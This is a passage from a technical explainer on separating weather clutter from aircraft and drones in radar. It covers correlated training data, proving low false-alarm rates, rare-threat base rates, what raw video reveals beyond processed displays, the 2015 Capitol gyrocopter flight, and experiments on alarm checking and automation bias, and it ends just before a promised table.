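The theory offers less protection against systematic labelling mistakes, because its guarantee for them assumes that a detector trained on correct labels would make no errors. If the classes overlap, even a deep network that fits its training examples perfectly will make errors on new echoes, though Zang and colleagues consider the condition easy for such a network to meet. In the example with 30 per cent of targets mislabelled, their penalty would also move the decision point to 71 per cent. They generated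 every mistake in their experiments by computer, whereas people probably make most of theirs on faint targets in strong clutter, where the classes overlap most.

### A thousand scans of one storm

Radars collect examples quickly, but many of the examples are nearly the same. If any two scans of a storm have a correlation of ρ, then n scans give as much information about the average storm as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

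independent scans. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand scans of one storm are worth about ten independent ones, and no amount of further recording of that storm would raise the total above ten. A hundred scans from each of ten storms would be worth about 92.

Similar examples can also make a classifier look better than it is. If scans from one storm appear in both the training data and the test data, the classifier can score well by recognising that storm. Researchers saw signs of this in rainfall-radar images that Météo-France, the French weather service, recorded over north-western France in 2016. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to separate ground clutter from rain. They scored it with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of clutter found with the share of "clutter" labels that were correct.

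The classifier scored 0.975 when its training and test data could include the same weather event, and 0.833 when the researchers tested it only on events it had never seen. They also changed the classification threshold and other details of the test, so shared events may not explain the entire drop. The exact scores are of little use for judging air defence radar, because a rainfall radar treats rain as the wanted signal and the test involved no aircraft or drones. But testing a classifier on a storm it has already seen is a problem for both kinds of radar.

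The French data also shows that a large number of examples may establish little. The researchers labelled 142,629 pixels of ground clutter, but these came from only 18 periods of clear weather. In the test on whole events, the classifier removed 76 per cent of the clutter, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 49 to 96 per cent. Eighteen independent examples would give an interval roughly that wide.

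### Proving a low false-alarm rate

Dependence also makes it hard to prove that a detector is good enough. If its false-alarm probability is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that p is below one in a million, engineers need a test so long that a detector with exactly that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing. That means

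(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives n of about three million, all without an error. If one false alarm occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million trials. This is still far fewer than the 100 million samples needed to set a threshold to within about 10 per cent, because the test only has to establish an upper limit.

Three million trials of receiver noise are easy to collect. One turn of the antenna in the Point Mugu example would be enough, because it covers 6.4 million cells. Collecting three million trials for a classifier that labels tracks would take more than eight years with a radar that produced a thousand clutter tracks a day, even if every track were independent. Tracks from the same storm are not independent, so engineers could count storms instead, but they would need 299 storms without a false alarm to show that fewer than one storm in a hundred causes one.

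### Rare threats

Threats may be so rare that even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms. Imagine one threat for every 10,000 clutter tracks, and a classifier that detects 99 per cent of threats and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of clutter tracks. For every 10,000 clutter tracks it will produce, on average, 0.99 true alarms and 100 false ones. The positive predictive value is

0.99 / (0.99 + 100) ≈ 1 per cent

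so about 99 of every 100 alarms are false, and operators may begin to dismiss them all. Training on more threats would hardly change this. Even if the classifier detected every threat, the share of true alarms would still be about 1 per cent.

Training on more clutter could lower the false-alarm probability. The next table shows how far that probability would have to fall, and how many error-free trials engineers would need to prove each level with 95 per cent confidence.

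| False-alarm probability per clutter track | False alarms per threat | Share of alarms that are true | Independent error-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 1% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 9% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 50% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 91% | 300,000 |

A second source of information could have the same effect as a much better classifier. If an independent check also detected 99 per cent of threats and wrongly confirmed 1 per cent of clutter tracks, requiring both to agree would cut false alarms to one in 10,000 clutter tracks and detection to 98 per cent of threats. About half of the remaining alarms would be true. But if the check used the same echoes as the classifier, the same storm might cause errors in both, and the gain would be much smaller.

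Because threats are rare, engineers also have few examples for training and testing. If a classifier detected all 20 attacks in a set of recordings, its true detection rate could still be as low as 86 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that it detects at least 99 per cent of attacks, at the same confidence, would take 299 detections without a miss. For a new type of missile, there may be no recordings.

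### Simulation, site adaptation and continual learning

Developers could reduce the problems of missing examples, wrong labels and distribution shift. A simulator can produce as many correctly labelled simulated threats as they want. A short recording may be enough to adapt a classifier to a new site, and continual learning (retraining during use) could keep it up to date as conditions change. None of this gives the classifier a new kind of measurement, so the overlap remains, and real attacks stay just as rare.

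Simulation helps only as far as the simulated echoes resemble real ones. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues compared their simulator with a recording from an airborne radar. For each combination of range and Doppler shift, they calculated how well the measured echo fitted the simulated ones and checked whether the result fell within the middle 95 per cent of simulated values. A perfect simulator would pass about 95 per cent of these checks. Theirs passed 20 per cent of the checks on one component of the result and 44 per cent on the other. An older model that ignored the height of the terrain passed none.

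The simulator is clearly better than the older model, but a classifier trained only on its output would face a distribution shift as soon as it was deployed. The comparison used just one measured recording, and the team had chosen its 100 scenes mainly for their variety of landscape, so it provides little evidence about simulated storms or birds. A simulator also cannot produce weather that its designers did not think to include.

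The evidence for site adaptation is more encouraging. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues took a network trained at the Bonneville Salt Flats and tested it at four other simulated sites. It worked best in central Kansas, where the echoes were statistically most similar to those at the salt flats. They then retrained about half of the network's parameters with 64 examples from each new site, compared with 90,000 in the original training, and this restored most of its advantage over the conventional method.

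However, the same software had simulated all the sites, and every example had a correct answer. The network also had to locate a target that was always present, so the test did not measure false alarms. Sixty-four examples may be enough to adapt a network, but far too few to show that it is reliable. If it made no false alarms in 64 independent trials, engineers could conclude only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the probability of a false alarm was below about 4.6 per cent.

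Continual learning needs labels for the new data, which are rarely available in time during operation. The classifier can be trained on its own answers instead, but if it mistakes the edge of a storm for an aircraft, that training will reinforce the mistake. In their study of changing sea conditions, Zang and colleagues warn that errors can build up in this way and that unnecessary updates use extra resources. They suggest retraining a detector only when its estimated error rate has risen substantially. They tested the error estimate but did not test the retraining.

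Each update also creates a new version of the software, and earlier trials don't establish its false-alarm rate. If engineers retrain a classifier every month, they may replace each version before it can complete a test that takes years. They can shorten the process by running old recordings through each new version, if someone has kept the data in a form the software can reprocess. This tests the software only on the weather in those recordings.

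## What does raw radar data show that the processed display leaves out?

Some errors remain after training, and an operator who sees only a symbol and a label has little evidence for spotting them. Raw video also shows the echo that produced the symbol and whatever surrounds it. Information theory gives the exact conditions under which this extra information can help.

### What processing can and cannot add

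Let X be what is actually in a patch of sky, Y the data that the radar recorded there, and Z the software's output, such as a plot or a label. Mutual information, written I(X;Y), measures in bits how much Y reveals about X. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. If the software gets all its evidence about that patch from Y, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Raw radar data are at least as informative about the scene as the processed display, a result known as the data-processing inequality. Anyone who has the raw data can run the software to produce the display, so the raw data alone reveal as much as both together, which is at least as much as the display alone. The difference in information is what someone who already has the display could still learn from the raw data.

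A processed display loses no information about whether a target is there only if it keeps everything in the raw data that bears on that question. Changing the display's colours need not lose any information, but applying a threshold usually does. Suppose a cell is equally likely to contain receiver noise alone or noise plus a target whose fluctuating echo averages 20 times the noise. The power in the cell then carries about 0.66 bits of information about whether the target is there. A threshold at 13.8 times the average noise, which gives one false alarm per million cells of noise alone, leaves about 0.33 bits, or half.

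Much of the loss comes from cells just below the threshold. A power of y times the average noise is

e^(20y/21) / 21

times as probable with the target present as without it. For a power equal to the average noise, this ratio is 0.12, which counts against a target. For a power of 10 it is about 650, which is strong evidence for one. The processed display shows nothing in either case, and no amount of skill will let an operator tell the two blanks apart.

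Real targets are rare. If only one cell in a million contains a target, a single echo 10 times as strong as the noise still leaves odds of about 1,500 to one against a target being there. If echoes of that strength appear on three successive scans, at positions that fit a course the operator had reason to expect, the odds become about 280 to one in favour, provided the fluctuations are independent from scan to scan. None of the three echoes would have produced a plot, so the tracker would have had nothing to connect, but an operator watching the raw video might notice the faint, repeated mark. Without an expected course the evidence is weaker, because noise has many more chances to line up by accident.

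A label such as "Drone, 90 per cent" usually leaves out more of the raw data than a plot does. The same label could describe a clear echo with an odd shape or a faint one with a typical shape, and the operator cannot tell which from the score.

The data processing inequality compares an output only with its own input. Raw video has already lost phase, so it is not the input to a Doppler filter, and a plot that includes Doppler speed may contain information that the video lacks. An operator with video but no Doppler can therefore be worse off than one with good plots. The inequality also applies to what an ideal observer could learn. A person may see more in filtered data because the filter removes distractions that an ideal observer would ignore.

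Other sources, such as a wind forecast, a second radar or a flight plan, may add information about the scene that the raw radar data never contained. A trained classifier also adds knowledge from its past examples, and an experienced operator adds knowledge from memory.

### Signs that separate weather from a target

The table lists signs that an operator can look for in raw video, and how much of each usually survives in a track.

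| Sign | Rain | Aircraft or drone | What remains in a track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extent | Often many cells, sometimes tens of kilometres | Usually one small cluster | The centre, and occasionally a size |
| Edges | Ragged, often fading out gradually | Shaped by the beam and the pulse | Nothing |
| Texture | Patches that brighten and dim separately | One blob that brightens and dims as a whole | Nothing |
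| Fading | Bright spots flicker but the wider area stays | The whole echo may vanish for a scan or more | Gaps, unless the tracker coasts through them |
| Growth | Spreads, splits or dies away over minutes | Keeps roughly the same size | Nothing |
| Drift | Follows the wind at the height of the rain | Can cross the wind or fly against it | Speed and heading |
| Position | Inside a wider rain area or on its edge | Anywhere | Nothing, unless the screen also shows weather |

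Drift survives best, because an operator can compare the heading of a track with the wind without seeing any video.

None of these signs is decisive alone. The core of a small shower can fit inside one cell, a drone can fly downwind, an aircraft can fly along the edge of a storm, and a formation of aircraft can produce a broad, uneven echo. The signs are more useful in combination, but several may come from the same feature of the storm and so provide less evidence than independent signs would.

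### An illustration: a steady contact that is the edge of a rain band

This invented example shows how one echo could look on the two kinds of display. A radar turns once every five seconds. On the processed display, a symbol labelled "drone" is 40 kilometres to the north and has moved east in a straight line for a minute at 12 metres a second (43 kilometres an hour). The screen around the symbol is empty, and the symbol looks like a steady contact.

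The raw video for the same minute shows a band of rain 30 kilometres long and 5 kilometres wide, also moving east at 12 metres a second. The symbol stays on the band's leading edge as the band moves 720 metres. The echo crossed the detection threshold on only eight of the twelve scans, and the tracker coasted through the other four. The eight detections came from several bright cells along the edge, up to 400 metres apart, and smoothing turned them into a straight line. Similar spots brighten and fade elsewhere along the edge, but none lasts long enough to start a track.

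The operator now has good reasons to doubt the drone label. CFAR detectors are prone to false alarms at the edge of rain, and the supposed drone has exactly the same velocity as the rain band. But a drone might be flying there at that speed, and the operator cannot rule that out from the video alone.

Waiting another minute could help, though the operator might not have that long if the target were a fast missile. In a minute, a drone flying east at 20 metres a second would pull 480 metres ahead of the band, or about three range cells of 150 metres. On a 30-centimetre screen showing everything within 100 kilometres, that distance is less than a millimetre, so the operator would have to zoom in to notice.

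### What wartime operators learned about clouds

During the Second World War, radar operators did the work now done by a detector, tracker and classifier. *Operation of Major Types of Radar*, part of a US Navy manual for radar operators, calls this skill "pipology", after the "pips" that echoes made on the screen. Operators read echo strength from a jagged line on an A-scope or from a map on a plan position indicator (PPI).

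The manual warned that a cloud echo often looks like an ordinary ship and could send a crew on a "wild goose chase" at night. The operator's first check was to track the echo and compare its course and speed with the wind. If they matched, the echo might be a cloud. The manual noted that this test was imperfect because winds higher up sometimes differ from those at the surface. To identify the contact with more certainty, the crew could point the fire-control radar at it and see whether it was on the surface or above it.

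A rain squall or fog bank was usually easier to recognise. Its echo was wide in direction and thick in range, and the manual describes it as fuzzy and lacy because rain has no solid surface. The operator needed the right display settings to see this. Four ships could merge into one pip on the long-range scale but separate on the short one, so the manual recommended studying an echo on the shortest scale possible. When an echo was too strong to show its shape, the manual recommended briefly turning down the receiver gain, or amplification.

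*Operational Limitations on Radar*, a chapter of another wartime Navy text, explains why the second step mattered. Many operators preferred low gain because it gave a clean picture with sharp contrast. But low gain hid weak echoes along with the noise, because an operator could detect those echoes only as a slight rise in the noise. A modern processed display with a high threshold also gives a clean picture but hides weak echoes.

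According to the chapter, weather echoes are hazy and fluctuate rapidly, but clouds occasionally produce sharp, bright echoes that seem to come from real targets. Fluctuation alone was a poor sign of weather, because the operators' manual says the pip from a single aircraft also bounces wildly. Like the manual, the chapter recommends checking several things together, including the size of the reflecting area, its height and its movement relative to the wind.

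Knowing the surroundings could change how an operator identified an echo. In one of the manual's exercises, a small, fluttering echo moves at about 35 knots, so the operator should suspect a fast patrol boat. If the same echo had been stationary near land, it might have been a buoy.

The manual told operators to report contacts they believed were false and explain why they thought so. An officer could then weigh those reasons against other information, which isn't possible when a classifier gives only a label.

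These texts are good evidence of what the Navy taught, but weaker evidence of how well the teaching worked. According to the manual, an experienced operator's identifications should be about 80 per cent correct, but it describes no test of this. Practised operators could also be wrong, and the second text mentions a false contact that drew fire for over an hour.

### Measuring what an operator can detect

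Wartime laboratories measured how well operators could notice a weak echo in receiver noise. Rivers (1971) turned those measurements into equations in *Models for Radar Displays*, a Georgia Institute of Technology report for the US Navy. In the equation for an A-scope, the weakest echo an operator can detect, relative to the average noise, is a constant multiplied by five factors, which represent the receiver's bandwidth, the apparent size of the pulse on the screen, the pulse rate, the viewing time and the number of cells on display.

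The factor for a rate of f pulses a second is

√[(1 + f/2000) / (f/2000)]

Below about 2,000 pulses a second, raising the pulse rate helps the eye average out the noise. The echo stays in one place while the noise around it changes, so more pulses make the echo stand out. To detect an echo nine times in ten at 12 pulses a second, operators in one set of measurements needed it to be about 1.6 times as strong as the noise. At 3,000 pulses a second, they needed an echo with less than a fifth of the noise power. The equations agree with both results to within about half a decibel.

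A person watching raw video averages many pulses by eye, and so can detect an echo weaker than the noise. A threshold applied to each pulse separately would nearly always miss it. Automatic detectors can also average pulses, so the advantage comes from using more of the data rather than from having a person watch. Rivers concluded that curves calculated for automatic detectors describe human performance adequately if the echo strength is calculated correctly.

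The comparison also suggests that operators accept more false alarms than automatic trackers do. Rivers matched operators to automatic detectors with false-alarm probabilities of about one in 1,000 in one case and one in 10,000 in another, whereas trackers typically need one in a million or less. The match is rough because the experimental data were scattered, but it is consistent with operators noticing many doubtful marks and then judging them.

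Unlike software, a human operator can miss a brief echo by looking at another part of the screen. If the echo disappears before the operator can look straight at it, the contrast needed to see it rises steeply with its angle from the line of sight. At 11.4 degrees, an echo needs ten times the contrast it would need in the line of sight. That is roughly the angle to the edge of a 5-inch screen for someone looking at its centre from 12 inches away.

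People may also be poor at combining faint evidence over long periods. A hearing experiment that Rivers cites found that listeners treated repeated chances to detect a signal as separate events. If radar operators do the same, their chance of detecting a target at least once in M looks is

1 − (1 − p)^M

where p is the chance on each look. With p at 10 per cent, ten looks give 65 per cent. Software that added up the echoes from all ten looks could do better, because it would also use those that were individually too weak to notice. Rivers adopted the formula only tentatively, since no one had verified it for radar operators.

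The equations describe an alert person looking for a steady target in receiver noise, with enough time to search the screen. They leave out boredom, fatigue, distraction and weather. Rivers warns that operators will generally do worse in practice.

He also reports a small test at sea, which is closer to the problem of clutter. Navy operators watched a PPI covering a patch of ocean full of boats, marked every target they found, and then stopped the antenna to measure each target's echo. Of the roughly 25 targets they found, two had peak echoes about ten times as strong as a typical sea spike, and the rest were stronger still. Even with raw video, the operators missed weaker boats among the echoes from the waves. The test did not include an automatic detector working on the same scenes, so it cannot show whether the operators or a detector would have done better.

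### A display that replayed the last sixteen scans

In 1980, the US Navy compared an ordinary shipboard PPI, the AN/SPA-66, with TIESPAD, an experimental display that put radar video on a television screen and replayed recent scans at high speed. Morin (1983) explains in the design's patent, *Time encoded spatial display*, that repeatedly replaying the last 16 scans lets an operator readily pick out moving targets from clutter. With a radar that turns once every four seconds, the replay would show about a minute of movement in roughly half a second.

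Storing 16 complete pictures took too much memory at the time. The patented system instead divided the screen into a 512 by 512 grid and stored three numbers for each cell: the strongest echo in the last 16 scans, the number of those scans on which the echo exceeded a threshold, and the most recent scan on which it did so. This took 12 bits per cell instead of 64.

The shortcut also changed what the operator saw. If an echo exceeded the threshold on scans 1, 5 and 9, the display would show it on scans 7, 8 and 9, each time at its greatest strength. An intermittent echo would look continuous, and the operator could no longer use fading as a clue to the echo's cause. The information argument implies a loss of this kind but doesn't establish whether it matters for the task.

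The trial, which *Comparative tests between TIESPAD and SPA-66 radar display* (1980) describes, used recorded radar video and simulated targets. Operators had three tasks.

| Task or measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Detecting targets in random noise | About equal on the two displays |
| Tracking one target through heavy clutter | Tracking in clutter more efficient on TIESPAD |
| Tracking several targets | No separate conclusion in the abstract |
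| Apparent signal-to-noise ratio | Worse on TIESPAD |

The testers also wanted a finer picture and better controls. Their abstract gives the direction of the differences but not their size.

TIESPAD discarded more of the video than a full recording would have and made echoes stand out less from the noise, but it helped operators follow a target through clutter, apparently because movement became easier to see. A less processed picture is therefore not always better for operators. However, the trial compared two ways of displaying video and did not test whether video helps an operator reject a false alarm from software.

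### The Washington gyrocopter

A flight to the US Capitol on 15 April 2015 shows what unfiltered radar data can reveal and how little it may help at the time. Douglas Hughes, a postal worker, flew a small gyrocopter from Gettysburg, Pennsylvania, through restricted airspace to the Capitol's west lawn.

Two weeks later, at the congressional hearing *Flying Under the Radar*, Michael Huerta, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explained that objects without a transponder appear to controllers as small dots, usually many of them. He said the FAA filters out most of these dots because controllers could not do their jobs with an unfiltered feed. The gyrocopter had appeared as one of these dots, and nothing distinguished it from the dots produced by objects that were not aircraft.

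After the landing, FAA staff searched the unfiltered data, knowing where Hughes had taken off and roughly when. A trained analyst found a slow-moving dot that appeared only intermittently, travelled from Gettysburg towards the Capitol and vanished at about the time of the landing. Huerta said the FAA now believed the dot was the gyrocopter.

NORAD's commander gave a consistent account in *Statement of Admiral William E. Gortney* (2015). He said that several sensors in the capital's air defence system had detected the gyrocopter, but its flight fell below the threshold the system used to separate aircraft from weather, terrain and birds. Fox News' *How did gyrocopter breach DC airspace* also quotes him as saying, "We did not have a detection." The two statements are compatible if he meant by the quoted remark that the system had never recognised the echoes as an aircraft.

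This was a missed target, the opposite of a false alarm. The testimony confirms that the less processed data still contained a track that controllers could not see. It does not show that an operator with that data would have caught the error during the flight.

The Department of Defense already had the FAA's unfiltered feed in real time, so it could apply filters suited to its own mission. Roll Call's *Gyrocopter Looked Like a Kite or Balloon on FAA Radar* (2015) reports that the gyrocopter looked like a flock of birds, a weather event, a kite or a balloon on that feed. People on the ground noticed it first. In the hearing record *Flying Under the Radar* (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, 2015), the chief of the US Park Police testified that an officer saw the aircraft near the Lincoln Memorial at about 1:20 p.m. It landed about three minutes later. The FAA received its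 first call about the flight at 1:24.

The analyst could find the track in the raw data much more easily than anyone watching live, because the analyst already knew the departure point, time and destination. Suppose the unfiltered data contained 500 slow, unidentified tracks that afternoon, and an unrelated track had one chance in 10,000 of matching all three. The analyst would then expect only 0.05 accidental matches, so a track that fitted would almost certainly be the right one. A live operator without those facts would have had 500 candidates and no reason to choose one over another.

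A journalist emailed the Capitol Police at 12:59 p.m. to ask about a plan to land a gyrocopter on the west front, and then telephoned. He gave no time for the flight, and officers were still making checks when the aircraft arrived. If someone had linked the message to the radar feed sooner, operators might have had reason to look more closely at slow dots approaching the city.

### Software can use raw data too

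Raw data gives an operator no lasting advantage over software that receives the same data. Software can in principle measure every sign in the table. On every scan, it can compare each echo with the surrounding rain, track the echo's growth and check its movement against the wind. Raytheon's cluster classifier already measures some of these signs, and other classifiers use Doppler data that the video lacks.

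Showing raw data to an operator is therefore justified only if the person adds something. That could be context, such as a phone call about a gyrocopter, a training exercise nearby or a ship that has just released chaff. Engineers could also give software much of this context, but only if they foresaw which facts would matter and arranged to supply them in a usable form.

A second possibility is that operators make different mistakes from the software. Their general accuracy matters less than their accuracy on the cases that fool the software. Suppose that 10 of 100 alarms are real and an operator wrongly dismisses 5 per cent of the real ones. If the operator recognises 70 per cent of the false alarms, an average of 9.5 real and 27 false ones remain, and the positive predictive value rises from 10 to 26 per cent. If the storm edges that fooled the software also fool the operator, who recognises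 only 20 per cent of the false alarms, 72 false ones remain and the value rises to just 12 per cent, though the operator could be equally accurate on ordinary echoes in both cases.

A third possibility is that an operator can help with unfamiliar echoes, such as the hail that looked like an aircraft, by describing what is odd about them and asking for another check. But the operator may not recognise the echo either, and designers can program software to give no answer when it cannot classify one. The choice between operator and software therefore depends on how often each flags the echoes it cannot identify.

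## Does access to raw data help people judge an alarm?

People who can look at the data behind an alarm check it far more often and ignore it far less, provided they have time. It is less certain that they judge it correctly. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments that did not involve radar, and in the most detailed of these, the data always showed whether the alarm was correct.

### Acting on an alarm and trusting silence

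Psychologists distinguish two ways of depending on an alarm system. Compliance means acting on an alarm as if the danger were real, and reliance means doing nothing as long as there is no alarm. Missed threats weaken reliance, while false alarms weaken compliance and, in some experiments, reliance too. An operator who has repeatedly seen the edges of storms labelled "drone" may react slowly to the next alarm or ignore it, which is known as the cry-wolf effect.

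Ignoring alarms is sometimes reasonable. Let p be the chance that an alarm is true, M the harm from ignoring a true alarm and F the harm from acting on a false one. Acting does less harm on average if

pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F/(M + F)

If ignoring a real attack and responding to a false alarm are equally harmful, it makes sense to act only when more than half of all alarms are true. If ignoring a real attack is 99 times as harmful, it makes sense to act when more than one alarm in a hundred is true. An air-defence crew may face great harm either way, since a needless response could mean firing a missile at an airliner, so it has good reason to want more information before acting.

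### Four experiments with an unreliable alarm

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested how people respond to alarms with and without access to the raw data. In their experiment, 256 students played operators in a simulated chemical plant. An automatic system checked the quality of each container's contents and showed a green light for a good product or a red one for a faulty product. The student had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass. Students also had to order chemicals at the same time, which took mental arithmetic.

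The alarm system caught 80 per cent of faulty containers and also gave an alarm for 40 per cent of good ones. The researchers kept those rates fixed and varied only the proportion of containers that were faulty, from 5 to 81 per cent, which moved the share of true alarms from 10 to 90 per cent. For each participant, 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of alarms were true. Everyone practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after each mistake, and then saw the system's actual figures. A correct decision earned two points, and a mistake of either kind lost two.

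| Experiment | Participants | What they could do | Behaviour when only 10% of alarms were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | Act or ignore | Acted on about 16% of alarms by the second half |
| 2 | 80 | Also check the data, in about 8 seconds | Checked almost every alarm |
| 3 | 60 | Also check the data, in about 14 seconds | Checked most alarms |
| 4 | 60 | Check the data, but with a third task to do | Ignored most alarms |

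In the first experiment, participants whose alarms were usually true acted on nearly all of them. Of the other 35 participants, whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored at least 90 per cent of alarms, 3 acted on almost all of them, and 16 acted on some and ignored others.

Acting on only some alarms was a poor compromise, because nobody could tell which ones were true. In the group where 10 per cent of alarms were true, ignoring every alarm would have been right 90 per cent of the time. Participants in that group who mixed their responses acted on about 20 per cent of alarms, and picking that many at random would have been right only 74 per cent of the time. Manzey and colleagues suggest that these participants were reluctant to do nothing when an alarm went off.

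The second experiment added a button that opened a coloured picture of the heat inside the container. The picture always showed the container's true state, but participants who opened it had to stop ordering chemicals. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. In the two groups with the fewest true alarms, nobody ignored 90 per cent of them, and only two people ignored more than half in the second part of the session.

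As a result, people made the right decision on 98 per cent of alarms when 10 per cent were true, but on only 87 per cent when 90 per cent were true. The second group usually acted without checking, and would have been right 90 per cent of the time if it had always acted. The participants seemed to accept a 10 per cent risk of responding needlessly but not a 10 per cent risk of missing a fault, even though either mistake lost them two points.

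In the third experiment, making the check take longer reduced checking a little in every group but left the pattern the same. Extra work had a larger effect in the fourth experiment, where participants also had to exchange coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order. Three of the twelve people in the group with the fewest true alarms now ignored more than 90 per cent of their alarms, and people whose alarms were true 70 per cent of the time acted on most of them without checking. Checking remained the most common response when 30 or 50 per cent of alarms were true.

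A storm can produce many false alarms at once, so a radar crew may have the least time to examine raw video when they need it most.

In the second experiment, when 98 per cent of green lights were correct, participants checked almost none of them. When 93 per cent were correct, they checked about 40 per cent. With the third task, the same drop in accuracy raised checking to only about 9 per cent. The radar equivalent of checking a green light is searching the raw video for a target that produced no plot, and a busy operator is likely to give that up early.

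### Checking more often and judging better

In these experiments, anyone who checked the raw data was bound to find the right answer. The rise in correct decisions therefore shows that people were willing to check, but it is little evidence of how well they would interpret ambiguous data.

Raw radar video is often ambiguous. Suppose an operator who looks at it correctly judges 80 per cent of both true and false alarms, a figure borrowed from the wartime Navy manual, which gave it for experienced operators' identifications. Out of 100 alarms, of which 10 are true, the operator would accept 8 true ones and 18 false ones, making 20 mistakes. Ignoring all 100 would result in only 10 mistakes but miss every threat. Raw data can therefore help operators even when it lowers their percentage of correct decisions, so a useful test has to count missed threats and accepted false alarms separately.

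How often people check also depends on how dangerous they think the situation is. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, asked 72 students whether a blurred grid of nine digits contained a 3. The grid disappeared after one second, and an imperfect automatic system suggested an answer. A right answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10. Students could give up 2 points to look again for three seconds, which raised their expected score only if it increased their chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points.

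Wiczorek and Meyer told some students that they were screening for cancer and others that they were sorting two types of tissue, but the points were the same for both groups. Among students whose system leaned towards false alarms, those who heard the cancer story looked again much more often. The story made no such difference with the other two systems. Students also looked again more often when the system reported no target than when it reported one. The researchers did not report whether the second look improved the students' answers.

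### What checking costs

Checking alarms takes time away from other work. When half or fewer of the alarms were true, participants in the second chemical-plant experiment placed about 61 correct orders, compared with 75 in the first, where participants could not check. The two experiments used different people, so the size of the drop is approximate, but it is about what one would expect. With 5 per cent of containers faulty, every hundred containers produce about 42 alarms. Checking all of these alarms takes more than five and a half minutes and finds four faulty containers.

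The delay can matter more than the lost work. A missile flying at the speed of sound covers 2.7 kilometres during an eight-second check and 4.8 kilometres during a 14-second one.

False alarms need not take time from other tasks if people ignore them. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots use a joystick to keep a cursor inside a rectangle, as a substitute for flying, while watching a small display for aircraft on a collision course. An automatic alerting system helped them find these aircraft. It produced as many false alerts as misses in one experiment and four false alerts for every miss in the other.

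Pilots complied less with the alert that gave more false alarms, but they were better at keeping the cursor in place. Wickens and Colcombe had predicted this, because a pilot who trusts the alert to catch nearly every conflict can stop watching the traffic display while the alert is silent. They concluded that some extra false alarms can be justified, since systems that miss conflicts seem to do harm. That supports setting a fairly low detection threshold, but the misses and false alerts were simulated, and a delay of a few seconds did no harm.

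### Looking at the evidence without taking it in

People who check an alarm can still follow the software when it is wrong because of automation bias, the tendency to give an automatic recommendation too much weight or to stop looking properly for evidence against it.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied this bias with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an automatic aid gave a diagnosis, and the participant could check it against tank levels, flow rates and graphs before ordering a repair. The participants were engineering students who had trained for hours and passed a test. The researchers had also told them that the aid was imperfect and to check its diagnoses.

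In the first experiment, the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Of the 42 people using it, 18 (43 per cent) followed the wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 people working without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault. Seven of the 18 people who followed the aid's error had not opened all the readings they needed, but the other 11 had. People who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it spent their usual time.

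The aid was still useful. People who had it diagnosed nearly all the other faults correctly, compared with about 91 per cent for those without it. If people kept following 43 per cent of wrong diagnoses, the aid would improve overall accuracy as long as fewer than about one in five of its diagnoses were wrong.

A second experiment, with 88 students, examined why people who had seen the right readings made the wrong decision. The researchers stopped the simulation right after each participant responded to a wrong diagnosis and asked what the readings had been. Eleven people had followed the aid's wrong diagnosis.

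| What the 11 people had done | Number |
|---|---|
| Left out some of the necessary readings | 6 |
| Opened every reading but could not correctly say what it had shown | 4 |
| Knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway | 1 |

Three of the four people in the middle row said that a nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was actually much too low. Knowingly discounting contrary evidence was the rarest cause, although 11 people are too few to tell how rare it is in general.

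An operator who has seen the label "drone" could glance at raw video of the edge of a rain band and mistakenly remember a compact echo, like a drone's. A record that the operator opened the video would not show that they used it to judge the alarm.

Of the people who had seen the aid fail once at the start of the session, 2 of 44 followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of 44 who had never seen it fail. Those who had seen a failure also kept checking more of the necessary readings, 97 per cent against 92, even as their trust in the aid recovered. This is a good reason to include classifier errors in operators' training, though the session lasted only hours and the effect might fade over months.

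### Does a second person help?

A second operator could catch what the first one misses. If each misses one error in ten, independently of the other, both miss only one in a hundred. But each may make less effort because the other is there, which psychologists call social loafing.

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested this with 36 people, again in a simulated chemical plant. The participants did two tasks of their own and supervised an automatic process, which they could check by opening two readings. Some believed they were supervising it alone. Others had met a partner, who sat behind a partition and had the same job, and they knew that a fault found by either would count for both.

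| Who supervised the process | Complete checks out of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 |
| One member of a pair | 85 |
| Both members of a pair together | 125 |

Each member of a pair checked about a quarter less than a person working alone. If both had checked at the solo rate, independently of each other, the pair would have covered about 137 of the 144 events, 25 more than one person alone. Because each member checked less, the pair missed about 12 of those 25 extra checks.

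Cymek and colleagues conclude that social loafing can cancel the benefit of a second person, but their data does not quite establish this. The pairs checked 11 per cent more events than the people working alone. That difference could easily be due to chance, but a study of 36 people is too small to rule out a useful gain. The automatic process also never failed, so the experiment counted checks rather than errors caught.

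The result gives a reason to divide the work. One person could watch the processed display while another judges the raw video without seeing the classifier's label, so that each is responsible for a separate task. The experiment did not test this arrangement.

### When people and software share a mistake

The more an operator's mistakes overlap with the software's, the less a check is worth. To see how much less, suppose that the software raises a false alarm for a fraction a of clutter tracks, and an operator looking at the same tracks would mistake a fraction b for threats. If ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, the chance that both are wrong about a clutter track is

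ab + ρ√[a(1 − a)b(1 − b)]

The next table uses a software error rate of 1 per cent and an operator error rate of 5 per cent.

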